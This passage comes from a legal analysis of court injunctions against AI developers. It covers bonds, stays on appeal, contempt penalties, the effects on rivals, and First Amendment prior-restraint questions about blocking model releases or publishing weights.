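A large bond does help the plaintiff, because the judge compares irreparable harms under Posner's formula, and a loss that the bond would repay isn't irreparable. Posting $575 million would therefore remove much of the harm that counts in the developer's favor. For a notice order, the developer's loss is small, and a token bond could cover it.

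### Plaintiffs who can't pay, and states

A nonprofit can't post anything like these sums. What happens then depends on the court:

- **Delaware.** The rule seems to require some security, though parties can agree by contract to do without. Klayman and Felger, in *Chancery Lacks Jurisdiction to Award Damages for an Improvidently Entered Injunction*, describe a ruling that the Court of Chancery can't award damages at all if nobody posted a bond. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *DG BF, LLC v. Ray* had treated *Guzzetta* as not squarely settling that question. If the company would be left with nothing, a judge has good reason not to waive the bond.
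- **California state courts.** A judge may waive the bond for a plaintiff who is too poor to provide one and can't find anyone to guarantee it.
- **Federal courts in the Ninth Circuit.** Judges may set a nominal bond, or none, if a real one would in effect keep the plaintiff out of court. They have done this in environmental cases.

A California statute exempts the state and its officers from injunction bonds, so Bonta would not have to post one. Florida lets the judge decide whether to require a bond when the state is the plaintiff. The federal rule exempts only the United States, so a state suing in federal court would depend on the judge's discretion.

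The bond exemption helps Bonta a great deal, but it also strengthens OpenAI's argument on hardship. Without a bond, the company could not recover its losses from a mistaken order, so all of them would be irreparable. A careful judge might respond by making the order short.

### What an appeal does to the order

A company can appeal an injunction immediately in federal court and in California, but needs the courts' permission in Delaware. It will ask for a stay, which would suspend the order during the appeal. Federal judges consider how likely the company is to win the appeal, whether it would suffer irreparable harm without a stay, and how a stay would affect other people and the public.

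The C&J judge issued his order on 25 November 2014 and stayed it the same day. The Supreme Court heard the case on 17 December and reversed two days later, so the 30-day injunction never took effect. The 2020 injunction against Uber and Lyft never took effect either. An appeals court suspended it within days, and the ballot measure exempted the companies before the suspension ended.

In California, an appeal generally automatically suspends an order to do something, while an order not to do something stays in force unless a judge suspends it. OpenAI could therefore put an order to install monitors on hold by filing a notice of appeal. If an order blocked it from releasing a model, it would have to persuade a judge to suspend the order before it could release the model.

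If a court stays an order against publishing weights, the company can publish them while the appeal is pending, which would in effect decide the case. A plaintiff should ask that any stay leave the ban on publication in place.

### Punishing a breach

Contempt can be civil or criminal. Civil contempt is meant to compensate the plaintiff or to make the company obey, for instance through a fine that grows every day until it does. Criminal contempt punishes what the company has already done, and the accused gets most of the protections of a criminal trial. The two can be hard to tell apart. In *United Mine Workers v. Bagwell* (1994), the US Supreme Court overturned $52 million in fines against a striking union because they were really criminal and the union hadn't had a jury trial.

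The ordinary penalties in California are small by a developer's standards. Contempt carries up to a $1,000 fine and five days in jail. Intentionally violating an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law costs up to $6,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing breach counts separately. A developer that defied the release order for 30 days might owe $180,000 while protecting $575 million in revenue. The state would argue that every customer who got access was a separate violation, which could make the sum far larger. It could also ask the judge to jail a responsible executive until the company switched the model off, which is a good reason to name particular officers in the order.

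A company is unlikely to defy an injunction openly, and is more likely to comply as little as it can. In 2021 Judge Gonzalez Rogers, who later heard Musk's case, ordered Apple to stop preventing app developers from telling customers about other ways to pay. When the order took effect in January 2024, Apple let developers link to other payment options but charged a commission of up to 27% on purchases made through those links. She held Apple in contempt in April 2025 and referred the matter to prosecutors. An appeals court largely upheld her ruling. By then, the dispute over compliance had lasted much longer than most training runs.

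Federal judges don't hold a company in civil contempt if there is a fair ground for doubting that the order forbade its conduct, so any gap in the sample orders could give the company a defence.

### Judges, rivals and wide release

Developers will object that a judge should not be running an AI laboratory. The strength of this objection depends on the order. A judge needs no technical knowledge to read minutes and see whether a board voted, but needs a lot to decide which containment tests a model must pass. The second sample order would need outside experts to be workable.

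Handing the decision to a government department doesn't guarantee expertise either. Anthropic complained that the June directive gave no details of the security concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards. It argued that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A court hearing meets some of those standards, because the plaintiff has to file evidence, the company can answer it and the judge must give reasons.

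Rivals are a harder problem, because a court can bind only the defendant and those who act with it. The June directive did affect another company, OpenAI, which limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, as Ghaffary and Eastland report. But that happened because the same officials could put pressure on both companies. A ruling by one trial judge binds no other court, though it might frighten other boards into checking their own procedures. The problem hardly arises with a notice order, which gives rivals almost no advantage.

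The commercial damage from a short stop may also be less than developers suggest. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, after an interruption of nearly three weeks. It still priced its stock market listing in November. Another company's losses could differ, though, and Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout.

OpenAI argues instead that a wide release is itself a safety measure. The Los Angeles Times reports that Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, compared AI with cars, which became safer through better roads and seat belt laws while people kept driving them. The comparison also supports the case for injunctions, because regulators can order a carmaker to recall a dangerous model but nobody can recall published weights.

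### Whether an order would restrain speech

A prior restraint is an official order that forbids speech before it happens, and American judges presume that these orders violate the First Amendment. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, over the government's objections. If releasing a model is speech, a plaintiff who tries to block a release faces a similar presumption.

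Several courts have treated computer code as speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit did so for encryption software and held that requiring the author to get a licence was a prior restraint, but it later withdrew the opinion. The Sixth Circuit agreed in 2000 that source code is protected. Two cases about orders against posting a program that unlocks encrypted DVDs are more useful to a plaintiff. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that code is speech but upheld the order because it was aimed at what the program does. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2003), the California Supreme Court held that an injunction protecting trade secrets in such code needn't be an unlawful prior restraint.

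No court appears to have decided whether a model's weights are speech. The case for treating them as speech looks weaker than it does for source code, because programmers read and discuss code, but nobody can read the meaning of billions of numbers. The developer would reply that the weights produce words, and that people have a right to receive those words.

Courts have begun to consider whether an AI's output is protected speech, but have settled little. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, ruling on a suit over a teenager's suicide, said she wasn't prepared at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that it is speech rather than conduct, and that treating it as conduct would let the government decide what answers an AI may give. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Jose ruled on a related question, whether the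 First Amendment protects social media platforms' decisions about posts. According to Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), which strongly opposed the ruling, the judge protected decisions to block posts but not decisions to recommend them. Anthropic also won a First Amendment case in 2026, in which the judge found that officials had punished the company for criticizing the government, as CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reports. Because that case concerned the company's own speech, the ruling leaves open whether Claude's answers are protected.

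Under the First Amendment, the type of danger probably matters more than the label. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, from the free speech group FIRE, relies on a case about a mushroom guide. Two readers needed liver transplants after trusting the guide, but the Ninth Circuit refused to hold the publisher liable because authors who feared such suits would stop sharing information. Banning a model because it might explain how to grow a pathogen is uncomfortably close to banning a book. But FIRE concedes that an AI can also be an agent that acts in the world, and that the First Amendment may not apply to those actions in the same way. An order to stop agents from breaking into computers restricts conduct more than speech. An order against a training run is even further from restricting speech, though a developer could argue that the Constitution also protects the work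 of preparing to speak.

The closest precedent for an order against publishing weights is *United States v. Progressive* (1979). A magazine planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which its author had pieced together from unclassified sources. Judge Robert Warren blocked it. He reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would delay it, while wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear annihilation. Posner later expressed much the same comparison as a formula. Warren's order lasted about six months, until a newspaper in the same city printed a letter containing similar information and the government dropped the case.
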